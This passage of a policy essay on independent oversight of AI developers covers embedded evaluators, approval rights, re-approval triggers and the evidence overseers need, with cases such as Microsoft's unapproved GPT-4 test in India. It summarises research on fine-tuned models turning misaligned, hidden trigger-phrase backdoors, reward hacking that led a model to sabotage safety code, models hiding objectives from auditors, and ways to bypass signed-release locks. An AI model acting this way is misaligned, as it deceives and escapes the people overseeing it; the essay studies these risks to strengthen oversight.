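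The accord also covers only part of the market. Amazon and Microsoft, which host frontier models for other organisations, have not signed it, and neither have the consultancies and smaller firms that fine-tune models for a bank or ministry. An organisation that hires one of these firms would have to write any external review into its own contract.

Anthropic announced on 18 September that its first embedded evaluator would be the consulting firm Accenture, working through Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the evaluators will test models and safeguards and can follow decisions about training and deployment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five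 years.

The two companies also sell AI together. In December 2025 they announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a practice built around Claude. Anthropic (2025) said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude and that the companies would jointly develop products for healthcare, finance and government. If Accenture's evaluators found that Claude was unsafe to use in hospitals, the finding would hurt their own firm's sales to hospitals.

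More than 100 AI researchers, including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on the day of the announcement. They asked that frontier AI companies neither own nor govern embedded evaluators, that evaluators have no other significant business with those companies, and that no payment depend on the findings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The joint business group seems plainly to violate the second condition. Nothing suggests that Accenture's pay depends on its findings, but even a flat fee gives an evaluator a reason to please a client who decides whether to renew the contract.

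Anthropic says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is important and urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from a pool or from governments. It is also in talks with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, about a role that METR would fund itself. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Another evaluator, AVERI, also refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, and its founder Miles Brundage said it took no compensation for an audit of Google DeepMind, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Refusing payment removes one source of pressure, but these evaluators still depend on the developer for access.

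That dependence gives a developer leverage over what evaluators publish. KPBS's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators have no uniform rules to rely on. According to a Reuters investigation in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports as late as 5 October, although both had publicly endorsed editorial independence in September. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek approval rights over a report's full text.

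The talks also covered a proposal to stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but could leave a small evaluator with a single client. Losing that client would end all of its income, compared with 20% if it had five equal clients. A waiting period between clients, with the evaluator's pay guaranteed, would protect the secrets and weaken its independence less.

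### A supervisor with its own money and a power to stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues object that embedded evaluators can observe and warn but cannot stop anything. Anthropic has compared its plan to bank supervision, but they reply that bank supervisors have three things the plan lacks: pay that the bank can't choose to withhold, a known series of steps for escalating a concern, and the power to order the bank to act as the last of those steps. Palmiter recounts that when rumours spread that SEC examiners would sit in the offices of large fund advisers, a senior manager reportedly predicted that the examiners would be "put in a box and forgotten". The story is third-hand, but an embedded evaluator without any power to act could easily be ignored in the same way.

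Rosenbacke and colleagues propose placing an independent supervisor inside each frontier developer. A concern would go first to a named senior person, then to the developer's board and finally to an independent outside body, with a time limit at each step. The supervisor could halt a short, published list of actions: starting a training run above a set amount of computing power, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox (a closed test environment). The supervisor would not report to the chief executive, and the developer could not dismiss them.

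All participating developers would contribute to a pool that pays the supervisors. Industry has paid for inspection collectively before. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) describe how a fatal boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865 led more than 20 entrepreneurs to found a boiler inspection association, which grew into the TÜV inspection system. A pool doesn't remove every conflict of interest, however. Koivula and Tlaie also warn that an assessor may own shares in an AI company because she used to work there, or may hope for a job there later. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore require a waiting period before a supervisor could work for the developer.

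Rosenbacke and colleagues' term sheet for the outside body caps any single contributor at 20% of its funding. If the same cap applied to the supervisors' pool, and only the accord's six signatories paid into it equally, each would supply about 17%. If one company left, the other five would each supply 20%, which the cap allows. If a second left, the remaining four would each supply 25%, which it does not. Two companies could therefore force a breach by leaving together, unless the pool had other contributors, such as the large investors whom Rosenbacke and colleagues also want to charge.

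The proposal is also unclear about who has the final say. One part would allow a short emergency stop that only the outside body could extend. But the term sheet describes a body that has no power to stop anything and instead judges and publishes developers' answers about who holds control. A developer facing a costly stop would exploit that inconsistency, so a contract would need to name who can extend the stop and for how long.

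Rosenbacke and colleagues support the design with 50 older mechanisms, from football referees to bank supervision, but say these are illustrations and don't show that the idea would transfer to AI. Three of the four researchers also work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind. Perhaps the most useful precedent is the New York clearing house, an association of banks that examined its members before the United States had a central bank. Its members' agreement, rather than a statute, allowed it to suspend or expel a bank that failed its examination. Membership was presumably valuable enough to make expulsion a serious threat.

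An appointing body has similar leverage over an operator because it is the operator's customer and can refuse to sign with any firm that rejects the overseer. Several hospitals that use the same operator could also pay into one pool, so that no single hospital's management would control the overseer's salary. This would be easier to arrange than a pool of rival developers, though it would help only while the hospitals could switch to another operator.

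### When the parties rewrite the contract

A supervisor created by contract is weakest when it is most needed. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a developer facing a stop on work worth several years of effort can withdraw, restructure itself or move the work outside the contract's scope. Fund directors have a firmer position because their role comes from statute and an adviser cannot negotiate it away.

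An overseer's role can also disappear when nobody is trying to avoid oversight. In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines roughly as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Large sums depended on the panel's decision, because OpenAI was to keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel confirmed AGI. Some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research would also end then or in 2030, whichever came first.

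OpenAI wanted at least some of those obligations to end sooner, and Microsoft would benefit if they lasted, so each had reason to distrust the other's judgement and want a neutral one. In April 2026 the two companies restructured their deal, and the payments now apparently run to a fixed date whatever OpenAI's technology achieves, which would leave the panel with nothing to decide. The companies had found a simpler way to divide the money, and nothing suggests that they wanted to silence the panel, but it had no right to be consulted about the change.

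The panel existed to settle a dispute between the two parties, so perhaps nobody lost much when they settled it themselves. But an overseer of a hospital's AI agent protects both the hospital and its patients, who don't sign the contract. If the hospital and the operator both find approvals tiresome, they can agree to drop the role just when patients need it.

One remedy is to make the overseer a party to the contract, so that its role cannot change without its signature. The hospital and the operator could still let the contract lapse and sign a new one without an overseer. To prevent that, the requirement for an overseer would have to be written into something hospital managers cannot change alone, such as the hospital's founding documents, the terms of its public funding or its insurance policy. An easier safeguard is to require the hospital to announce any change to the overseer's role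 publicly, say, 90 days before it takes effect. That would not stop a hospital and an operator determined to make the change, but it would give regulators and patients time to object.

### The developer as overseer of those who run its model

A developer has a financial stake in the firms that run its model, because it earns more as they sell more, and the appointing body didn't choose it to oversee them. It does know the model better than they do, and it can refuse to supply a firm that breaks its terms. But Anthropic depends on Amazon, Google and Microsoft for much of its revenue, so cutting off one of them over a safety concern would be very expensive. With a small operator, the developer may instead be too quick to refuse, since it can profit from shutting out a firm that competes with one of its own products.

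Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War shows what can happen when the appointing body rejects the developer's claim to set limits. Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department refused any such restrictions and wanted to be free to use the model for every lawful purpose. It then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using the company's technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

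Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. In court, the company argued that the government was punishing it for speaking out. The department held that the law and the government should decide how the armed forces use a tool, and that a private supplier should have no veto. It also argued that a company able to influence its models was itself a security risk, because it could build its own preferences into a system the armed forces relied on.

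In August 2026 the federal court in California found that one of the two declarations unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. In September the appeals court in Washington accepted the security argument and upheld the other. Both rulings can stand because the declarations rest on different statutes. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, as The Next Web reported that month. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

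The department had a reasonable objection to Anthropic as an overseer, whatever one thinks of the department's response. Nobody had appointed Anthropic to supervise the armed forces, and the limits it set were terms of sale whose observance it could not monitor. Anthropic also trained the model, so it had a way to influence the model's use outside the contract. The objection is much weaker against an overseer who is chosen by the appointing body and has no part in training. Such a person could refuse to approve a new use of the model but could not change how the model behaves.

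The dispute also shows why independence from the appointing body matters. The designation threatened Anthropic's sales to defence contractors, not just the contract in dispute, so the department could punish a refusal through the company's other business. A June 2026 executive order gives federal agencies a say in which firms get early access to new models. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, similarly warned that moves like this could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. An overseer with nothing else to sell to the government would have less to lose by refusing it. The developer could still give such an overseer test results and technical advice, but would have no vote on whether the work goes ahead.

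## Which decisions need approval, and when a changed model needs it again

An overseer can refuse only the decisions a firm must submit to it. The argument's second premise is that the decisions that matter require approval, and a contract can fail to ensure this in two ways. The approval right may be weaker than it sounds, or it may be triggered only by an event that doesn't occur when the agent's behaviour changes. In the second case, a firm could retrain an agent several times a year without seeking approval.

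### Four rights that sound alike

Under a right to notice, the firm must tell the overseer about a change but can then go ahead. Under a right to consultation, it must also ask for the overseer's view, which it can ignore. Under an objection right, the firm can proceed after a set period unless the overseer refuses. Under an approval right, it must wait until the overseer agrees, however long that takes.

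A right to object and a right to approve have different results when the overseer is slow. Suppose an operator sends a hospital a new version of its agent on 20 December and the overseer is away until 5 January. If the overseer has ten days to object, the new version goes live unreviewed on 30 December, whereas if the overseer must approve the change, the old version keeps running. But an approval right also lets an overseer block an urgent repair by doing nothing, so it would be a mistake to require approval for every change.

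U.S. drug regulation combines several of these rights. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts changes to an approved drug into tiers by how much they could affect its safety or effectiveness. The last column of the table shows how an AI contract might copy these tiers.

| Possible effect | What the drug maker must do | A similar change to an AI agent |
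|---|---|---|
| Substantial | Wait for the FDA's approval | New weights, or the power to issue refunds |
| Moderate | Notify the FDA 30 days before shipping, and wait if it objects | A new search tool for reading documents |
| Moderate, for certain changes such as a stronger safety warning | Notify the FDA and go ahead at once | A lower spending limit |
| Minimal | Describe the change in the next annual report | A move to identical servers |

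Under the third tier, a drug maker that learns of a new side effect can warn patients immediately, and the FDA checks the wording afterwards. An operator should likewise be able to take a dangerous tool away from an agent without waiting for approval.

### Approving the firm and approving each product

Fund directors can leave individual trades to the adviser because a single trade rarely does much damage and investors can see the fund's price every day. Drug companies that hire an outside factory approve both the factory and the medicines it makes.

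The FDA's guidance *Contract Manufacturing Arrangements for Drugs* (2016) describes how a company that owns a drug can divide quality decisions with a factory it hires. The owner first evaluates the factory. The two then sign a quality agreement, which settles who tests the ingredients, who investigates a failure, and which changes need the owner's consent. The owner can delegate most of the work, but its own quality unit still has to approve or reject the finished product.

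Under EU Directive 2001/83, a named individual with prescribed training, called a "qualified person", must certify that each batch of a drug was made and checked according to the drug's licence before the batch can be sold. Qualified persons often work for the manufacturer, which weakens their independence because the firm they check also pays them. But national authorities can discipline or suspend them for neglecting the job, which gives them a personal reason to be careful.

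A failure in 2021 shows why the second approval is worth having. Johnson & Johnson had judged Emergent BioSolutions, a contract manufacturer in Baltimore, fit to make its covid-19 vaccine. Emergent was making ingredients for both that vaccine and AstraZeneca's, and it contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's, enough for up to 15 million doses, with material from AstraZeneca's. Johnson & Johnson's earlier judgement did not prevent the error, but quality checks caught it before any of the batch reached patients.

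The natural unit for approval, and the AI counterpart of a batch, is a release, meaning one exact combination of model version, standing instructions, tools, permissions and filters. Every copy of a set of weights is identical, but an operator can change the version or any of the other parts. An overseer who approves only the weights therefore leaves the rest of the release unapproved.

Drug testing also relies on knowing what to measure. A chemist can check the dose and purity of a simple pill against written limits. Drugs made in living cells are harder to check because their molecules are too complex to describe completely with tests. Their manufacturers control the production process tightly, and after a change they run comparability studies to see whether the old and new products behave alike.

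Tests of a changed product can miss serious risks. In 1998 Johnson & Johnson changed the stabiliser in Eprex, an anaemia drug sold outside the United States, but left the active ingredient alone. Over the next few years, a growing number of kidney patients developed antibodies that shut down their production of red blood cells. Routine tests had not revealed the risk, and researchers still disagree about the exact cause. A fine-tuned model is more like Eprex than like a simple pill, because nobody has a complete list of the properties to test.

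### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft set up something close to product approval for frontier models through their joint Deployment Safety Board. In an account of its safety policies written for the British government, Microsoft (2023) dates the board's processes to 2021. The companies defined capability thresholds, and a model that reached one was due for review before its first release or before its deployment in a later product. Staff documented for the board the risks they had found and how they had dealt with them. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, went through this process. Microsoft ran a separate safety review of each product built on GPT-4.

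The right was attached to the product and came early enough to be useful. But the board belonged to the two companies that stood to gain from a launch, so it was not independent.

The board's best-known case was in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing there in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. According to the article, which the NZ Herald republished, Kokotajlo heard that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval. The board reportedly learned of the test from accounts of Bing acting strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop the wider launch. Fortune (2023) reported that people in India appeared to have used the chatbot months before its erratic behaviour made front-page news in the United States.

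Microsoft has changed its account of the Indian tests. In February 2023 it told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, using "earlier models". In 2024 its spokesman Frank Shaw denied that the tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it. In April 2026 The New Yorker reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) reports that Microsoft then confirmed it had used GPT-4, but doesn't quote the confirmation.

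If that is right, we know which model was running. The claim that the board hadn't approved the test comes from people who were at OpenAI and from reporters who interviewed insiders. It seems likely to be true, since several accounts agree, though some may share the same sources. OpenAI's reply in 2024 did not mention India. A spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

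OpenAI's directors learned of the test by accident. *OpenAI #16*, a newsletter commentary by thezvi, quotes The New Yorker's account of an employee taking the director Tasha McCauley aside after a meeting to ask whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it during many hours of briefing.

Two other episodes are easy to confuse with the Indian test. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, describes the first. It recounts that in the winter of 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, and that Helen Toner, a director, later learned that the joint board had approved only one.

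The second came up in court in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a non-profit into a profit-making company. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified under oath that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no (Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). Dupré doesn't name the model, but Hagey's book tells a matching story about GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in November 2023. The jury sided with Altman, and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026). But the case was about OpenAI's founding purpose, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Murati or Altman was right about the lawyers.

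The GPT-4 Turbo dispute was about whether a changed model needed review. The thresholds were evidently open to dispute, and the people arguing for an exemption worked for the company that wanted to release the model. A contract can avoid this by letting the overseer decide whether a change needs approval and requiring review by default until it decides.

In India the problem was more basic, because Microsoft could run the model without the board's agreement and the board apparently had no way of noticing. Even if Microsoft's original denial was correct and no OpenAI model was involved, people at OpenAI still could not tell which model their partner was running. In practice the board's approval right worked like a right to be consulted. The Tribune, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes a case of actual consultation, in which OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slowly in adding GPT-4 to Bing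 and Microsoft added it anyway.

A technical lock would make an approval right harder to ignore. The overseer could compute a fingerprint of the approved files, a short number that changes if any weight or instruction changes, and sign it with a private key. The software that runs the agent would refuse to load anything without a valid signature. Alternatively, the weights could stay encrypted until whoever holds the key releases it. An appointing body that manages the key to its customised model on Bedrock could give control of that key to its overseer.

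A firm that controls the machines can get around either lock by replacing the software that checks signatures or keeping an unencrypted copy. A lock works best if the host and the operator are separate firms and the host enforces it. In India, Microsoft was both host and operator. Where one firm does both jobs, the contract should at least specify what happens if it runs an unapproved release, such as an immediate right to dismiss it and the loss of its fee for that period. Locks also stop honest mistakes, which are probably more common than deliberate evasion.

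### How training on one task changes behaviour on others

If a firm fine-tunes a model to write code, the overseer needs to check more than the code. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that this kind of training can also change how a model behaves on other subjects. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They removed examples with comments or variable names that gave the flaw away. The training data contained nothing about ethics, politics or the treatment of people.

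The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests. It also behaved badly in ordinary conversation. The researchers asked it eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model graded about 20% of the answers as misaligned, meaning that they expressed harmful aims or gave harmful advice. Some argued that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had chosen beforehand, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

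Two controls help explain the result. A model trained on 6,000 examples of secure code showed no misalignment, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. Another model was trained on the same insecure code, but in its examples the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a computer security class. That model also stayed aligned. The difference seems to lie in what the examples imply about the assistant, which harms a trusting user in the original dataset but does what the user wants in the control.

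The researchers also compared the insecure-code model with one trained to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code model refused such requests far more often but was more likely to give a harmful answer to an innocent question. An overseer who tested only for refusals could therefore rate it as safer.

In a further experiment, the training examples contained insecure code when the user's message included a trigger phrase, and secure code otherwise. The trained model gave misaligned answers about half the time when the phrase was present and less than 0.1% of the time when it was absent, so an overseer who didn't know the phrase would have found almost nothing wrong.

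Later work made the effect stronger and easier to produce. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and the answers were almost always coherent. The highest earlier rate for a model that anyone could download was about 6%. The researchers found the effect even in a model with half a billion weights, tiny by current standards. Betley and colleagues reported rates of up to 50% in an extended version of the original study, published in *Nature* in January 2026. The more capable GPT-4.1 did worse than GPT-4o.

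A second paper from 2026, Soligo, Turner and colleagues' *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, investigates why the harm spreads. Training adjusts weights that the model uses for many tasks, and it favours whatever adjustment fits the examples most efficiently. Becoming harmful in general turns out to be a more efficient way of giving bad medical advice than becoming harmful only about medicine. To get the narrow version, the researchers had to add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

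$$L = L_{\text{medical}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

Here $L_{\text{medical}}$ is low when the model reproduces the bad medical advice. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far its answers on other subjects have moved from the original model's, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty for that movement. With the penalty, the model gave bad medical advice and behaved normally elsewhere. The general version fitted the training data with a smaller change to the weights, and when the researchers removed the penalty and kept training, the narrow model drifted towards the general one.

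An overseer could therefore require a fine-tuner to use a similar penalty during legitimate training, so that a complaints agent learns about complaints and otherwise stays close to the approved model. The penalty would protect only against changes that the questions in the comparison set cover, and it might make the agent somewhat worse at its job.

All this applies to a respectable consultancy too, because ordinary training data can also make a model less safe. The training data discussed so far was bad on purpose, and the secure-code model was fine. But in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers, and the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from about 6% to 32%. The model is old, and developers have improved their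 safeguards since, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current models.

The spread need not involve anything harmful either. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model to use outdated names for birds. In unrelated conversations, the model then behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and named the telegraph as a recent invention. An overseer of a bird-identification tool would probably not think to test for that.

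Sloppy grading is the most likely source of trouble in commercial fine-tuning. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training programme where it could use them. Once it learned to cheat, it began to behave badly in other ways. When the researchers asked it to help with code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Standard safety training made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. A fine-tuner that rewards an agent for each complaint it closes might unintentionally create similar opportunities to cheat.

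Misalignment caused by fine-tuning is often reversible. OpenAI researchers identified patterns of internal activity that resemble a "toxic persona" and become stronger in misaligned models (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They restored good behaviour by training on a few hundred benign examples. A fine-tuner that finds the problem can therefore probably fix it with little extra training, but it has no particular reason to look for the problem if approval covers only the trained task.

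### What should trigger a fresh approval

Approval lapses after a material change, meaning one large enough that the earlier decision no longer covers the product. A contract needs a test for recognising such a change. The EU uses computing power for a related purpose. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a firm that modifies a general-purpose AI model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Its duties as provider cover only the modification. If the firm can't find out the original figure, the Commission uses a third of a fixed threshold instead. For the most capable class of models, that third is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations.

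Computing power is easy to record and hard to dispute. But the threshold, a third of the computing power used in the original training, is far above ordinary fine-tuning, and the Commission itself expected few modifications to reach it at first. Betley and colleagues repeated their insecure-code experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. At a generous 500 tokens, or pieces of text, per example, their 6,000 examples come to 3 million tokens. Alibaba trained the general Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion. Processing a token takes about as much computing power in fine-tuning as in the original training, so reaching the threshold would take about 6 trillion tokens, two million times as many as the experiment used. The rule is probably sensible for deciding who must publish documentation about a model, but as a trigger for approval it would miss nearly every modification.

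The AI Act has a second test that fits better. A change to a high-risk system is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. Anyone who makes such a change takes on the provider's duties. This test is based on a change's effects rather than the resources used to make it, but somebody still has to find out whether the change affected compliance.

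The most direct trigger for a new review is a change in measured behaviour. The overseer keeps a fixed set of test cases, runs them on the approved release and the proposed one, and requires a full review if the results differ by more than an agreed margin. Rare failures take many tests to detect, however. An agent that fails 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row, because $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in failures from 1% to 2%, an overseer needs roughly 2,300 tests of each version. An automated test suite can easily run that many, but a panel of doctors can't read that many transcripts.

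Tests also miss problems they weren't designed to detect. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and endorse their doubtful ideas. OpenAI later said that its standard evaluations and trials with users had looked good, but that it had no test specifically for flattery. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway and began withdrawing it within days. Overseers should probably give some weight to such concerns, even when no test results support them.

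New tools and permissions should separately trigger a new approval, because they can make an agent more dangerous without changing its behaviour in any test. Suppose a hospital's agent drafts appointment changes, 2% of them are wrong, and staff catch most of the errors when they enter the changes by hand. If the hospital lets the same agent edit the calendar directly, all of those errors reach patients.

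Standing instructions are even easier to change, and changing them can matter as much as new weights. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler on the social network X. xAI said the underlying model wasn't responsible and blamed a change to the code that supplied the chatbot's instructions. The change had been live for 16 hours. An approval clause that mentioned only weights would not have covered that change.

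A new base version from the developer should always require fresh approval, whoever decided on it. Fine-tuning doesn't carry over automatically, so the firm has to repeat its training on the new model. The same examples may then have a different effect, as they did with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

| Trigger | Main advantage | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power above a threshold | Easy to record | Almost all ordinary fine-tuning |
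| Measured change in behaviour | Closest to what matters | Anything outside the tests, including hidden trigger phrases |
| New tools, permissions or instructions | Easy to define in advance | Changes to the weights |
| New base version | Hard to overlook if the contract names a version | Changes made on top of the same version |

The simplest workable rule is that any change to a release's weights, tools, permissions or instructions needs at least a quick review, and the results of the overseer's tests determine how thorough that review becomes. The rule's weakness is the number of reviews it requires. An operator that makes three changes a week would need about 150 a year, and an overseer who faces that many will soon be signing without reading.

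Medical device regulation offers a partial solution. The FDA lets the maker of an AI-enabled device submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what results it must achieve. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without asking again. An AI contract could similarly let an operator refresh the examples in a complaints agent's instructions, provided that the new release passes the agreed tests. Changes outside the plan would go to the overseer. The overseer could then concentrate on unusual changes, but would have to trust the tests for routine ones.

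### Retraining TikTok's recommendations

The largest public example of oversight of retraining involves TikTok's recommendation algorithm rather than a language model. The algorithm learns from users' behaviour which video to show next. A 2024 US law required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to give up control of the American app, partly because officials feared that the Chinese government could use the algorithm to influence Americans. In September 2025 President Trump approved a plan for trusted security partners to retrain the recommendation models that use Americans' data and to monitor later updates.

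The deal closed on 22 January 2026. Under the terms announced that day, a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took responsibility for retraining, testing and updating the algorithm on American users' data. Oracle, a US cloud company, hosts the algorithm, helps review its source code, and audits whether the venture meets its national security terms. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each own 15% of the venture. ByteDance keeps 19.9%, just under the law's limit of 20%. According to press reports, ByteDance still owns the underlying algorithm and licenses it to the venture.

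Retraining on new data can change what the system recommends, but some earlier tendencies may remain, especially if the venture starts from ByteDance's design or existing weights. The announcement included no measure of how different the retrained algorithm had to be, and it named no body outside the venture that would have to approve each new version. Oracle comes closest to an overseer, but it earns money from the venture's success both by hosting the system and by owning part of the company it audits.

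Within days, some users complained that their videos were getting no views and accused the new owners of suppressing criticism of Trump, and California's governor called for an investigation. The venture blamed a power failure at a data centre. That explanation is plausible, and technical faults affected many other parts of the app at the time, but the public had no independent comparison of the old and new algorithms to check it against. An overseer who had run the same test accounts through both versions before the switch could have provided useful evidence.

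### What the contract should say about changes

The most useful contract clause names the exact version of the base model. Developers commonly offer models under both dated names, which refer to a fixed version, and general names, which refer to whichever version is newest. An agent built on a general name can therefore change without its operator doing anything. If the contract requires a dated version, the operator has to request approval before switching to a new one.

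Developers eventually retire dated versions, so the contract also has to cover retirement. Anthropic has promised customers, in its deprecation policy, at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. If a hospital's overseer needs 90 days to test a replacement, the hospital could spend a month with no approved agent. The operator could agree to propose a successor well before any retirement notice, or buy access from a cloud host that supports old versions for longer. Otherwise the overseer will be under pressure to approve whichever replacement is ready by the deadline.

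A fine-tuner needs different terms, since it may deliver only a few times a year. Each delivery should come with a description of the training data and of how the firm graded the model's attempts, because Betley and colleagues found that two datasets containing the same insecure code can produce very different models. The overseer should test the model on subjects unrelated to the task, both in conversation and as a working agent, since a clause that covers only performance on the trained task would leave out the kind of change they found. With those terms, approval can cover most of the decisions that matter.

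Emergency changes need a rule like the FDA's third tier. The operator should be free to remove a tool, lower a limit or return to an earlier approved release immediately, then report the change to the overseer within, say, a day. Returning to an earlier release is safer than rushing out a new fix because the earlier release has already been tested. But it may no longer work with the systems around it, and a stricter filter can also cause harm, for example by stopping an agent from passing on a patient's urgent message. The overseer should therefore review emergency changes soon afterwards and have the power to reverse them.

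## What the overseer must be able to see

The argument's third premise is that overseers see enough, early enough, to tell a good proposal from a bad one. Otherwise, an approval right doesn't help. The law requires fund advisers to give directors the information they reasonably need, and an AI contract can require the same of an outside firm. But while an adviser knows its own costs, a fine-tuner may not know how its training has changed a model. The overseer therefore needs evidence it can check itself, and it needs different kinds of evidence to answer three questions.

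| Question | Main evidence | What the evidence can't show |
|---|---|---|
| What did the firm do to the model? | Training data, grading rules, logs, copies saved during training | What the model learned from it all |
| What does the model do now? | Behavioural tests, records of real use, comparison with the earlier model | Rare failures, and behaviour that disappears under test |
| Is the running model the approved one? | Statistical tests of its answers, signed reports from the hardware | Whether the approved model was safe |

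An overseer can have good evidence on one question and still lack it on another. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards, but the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, could not properly test the final configuration. The institute had to rely on OpenAI's word about the version that the public received.

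### What the firm did to the model

A fine-tuner's records are often small enough to inspect. A person can sample a few thousand training examples in an afternoon, and another model can read all of them. The overseer also needs the grading rules, which show what the firm rewarded. Checkpoints, the copies of the weights that a firm saves at intervals during training, let the overseer find when a behaviour first appeared.

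In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested how much access to a model's weights and training data helps auditors. They trained a model to pursue whatever it believed an automated grader would favour, trained it to hide that aim, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. The experiment was small, but the task was very close to an overseer's job.

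An overseer can read all of the training data and still miss what it teaches a model. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a fondness for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second copy of the original model on those lists. The second copy then named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. Misaligned behaviour could spread the same way. The effect largely disappeared when the two models were built on different base models. Fine-tuners often use one model to write training examples for another, so the contract should require them to disclose which model wrote the data.

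A firm could also hand over false records. To check them, the overseer can pick two neighbouring checkpoints, train from the earlier one on the data listed in the log, and see whether the result closely matches the later one. Small differences are normal because chips round their calculations differently. Suppose a log covers 20 stretches of training and the records for four of them are false. Rerunning five stretches at random gives a 72% chance of including at least one of those four. If the records for only one stretch are false, the chance is 25%. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes more efficient checks, but any such check needs access to the weights and some computing power.

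### Comparing the model before and after

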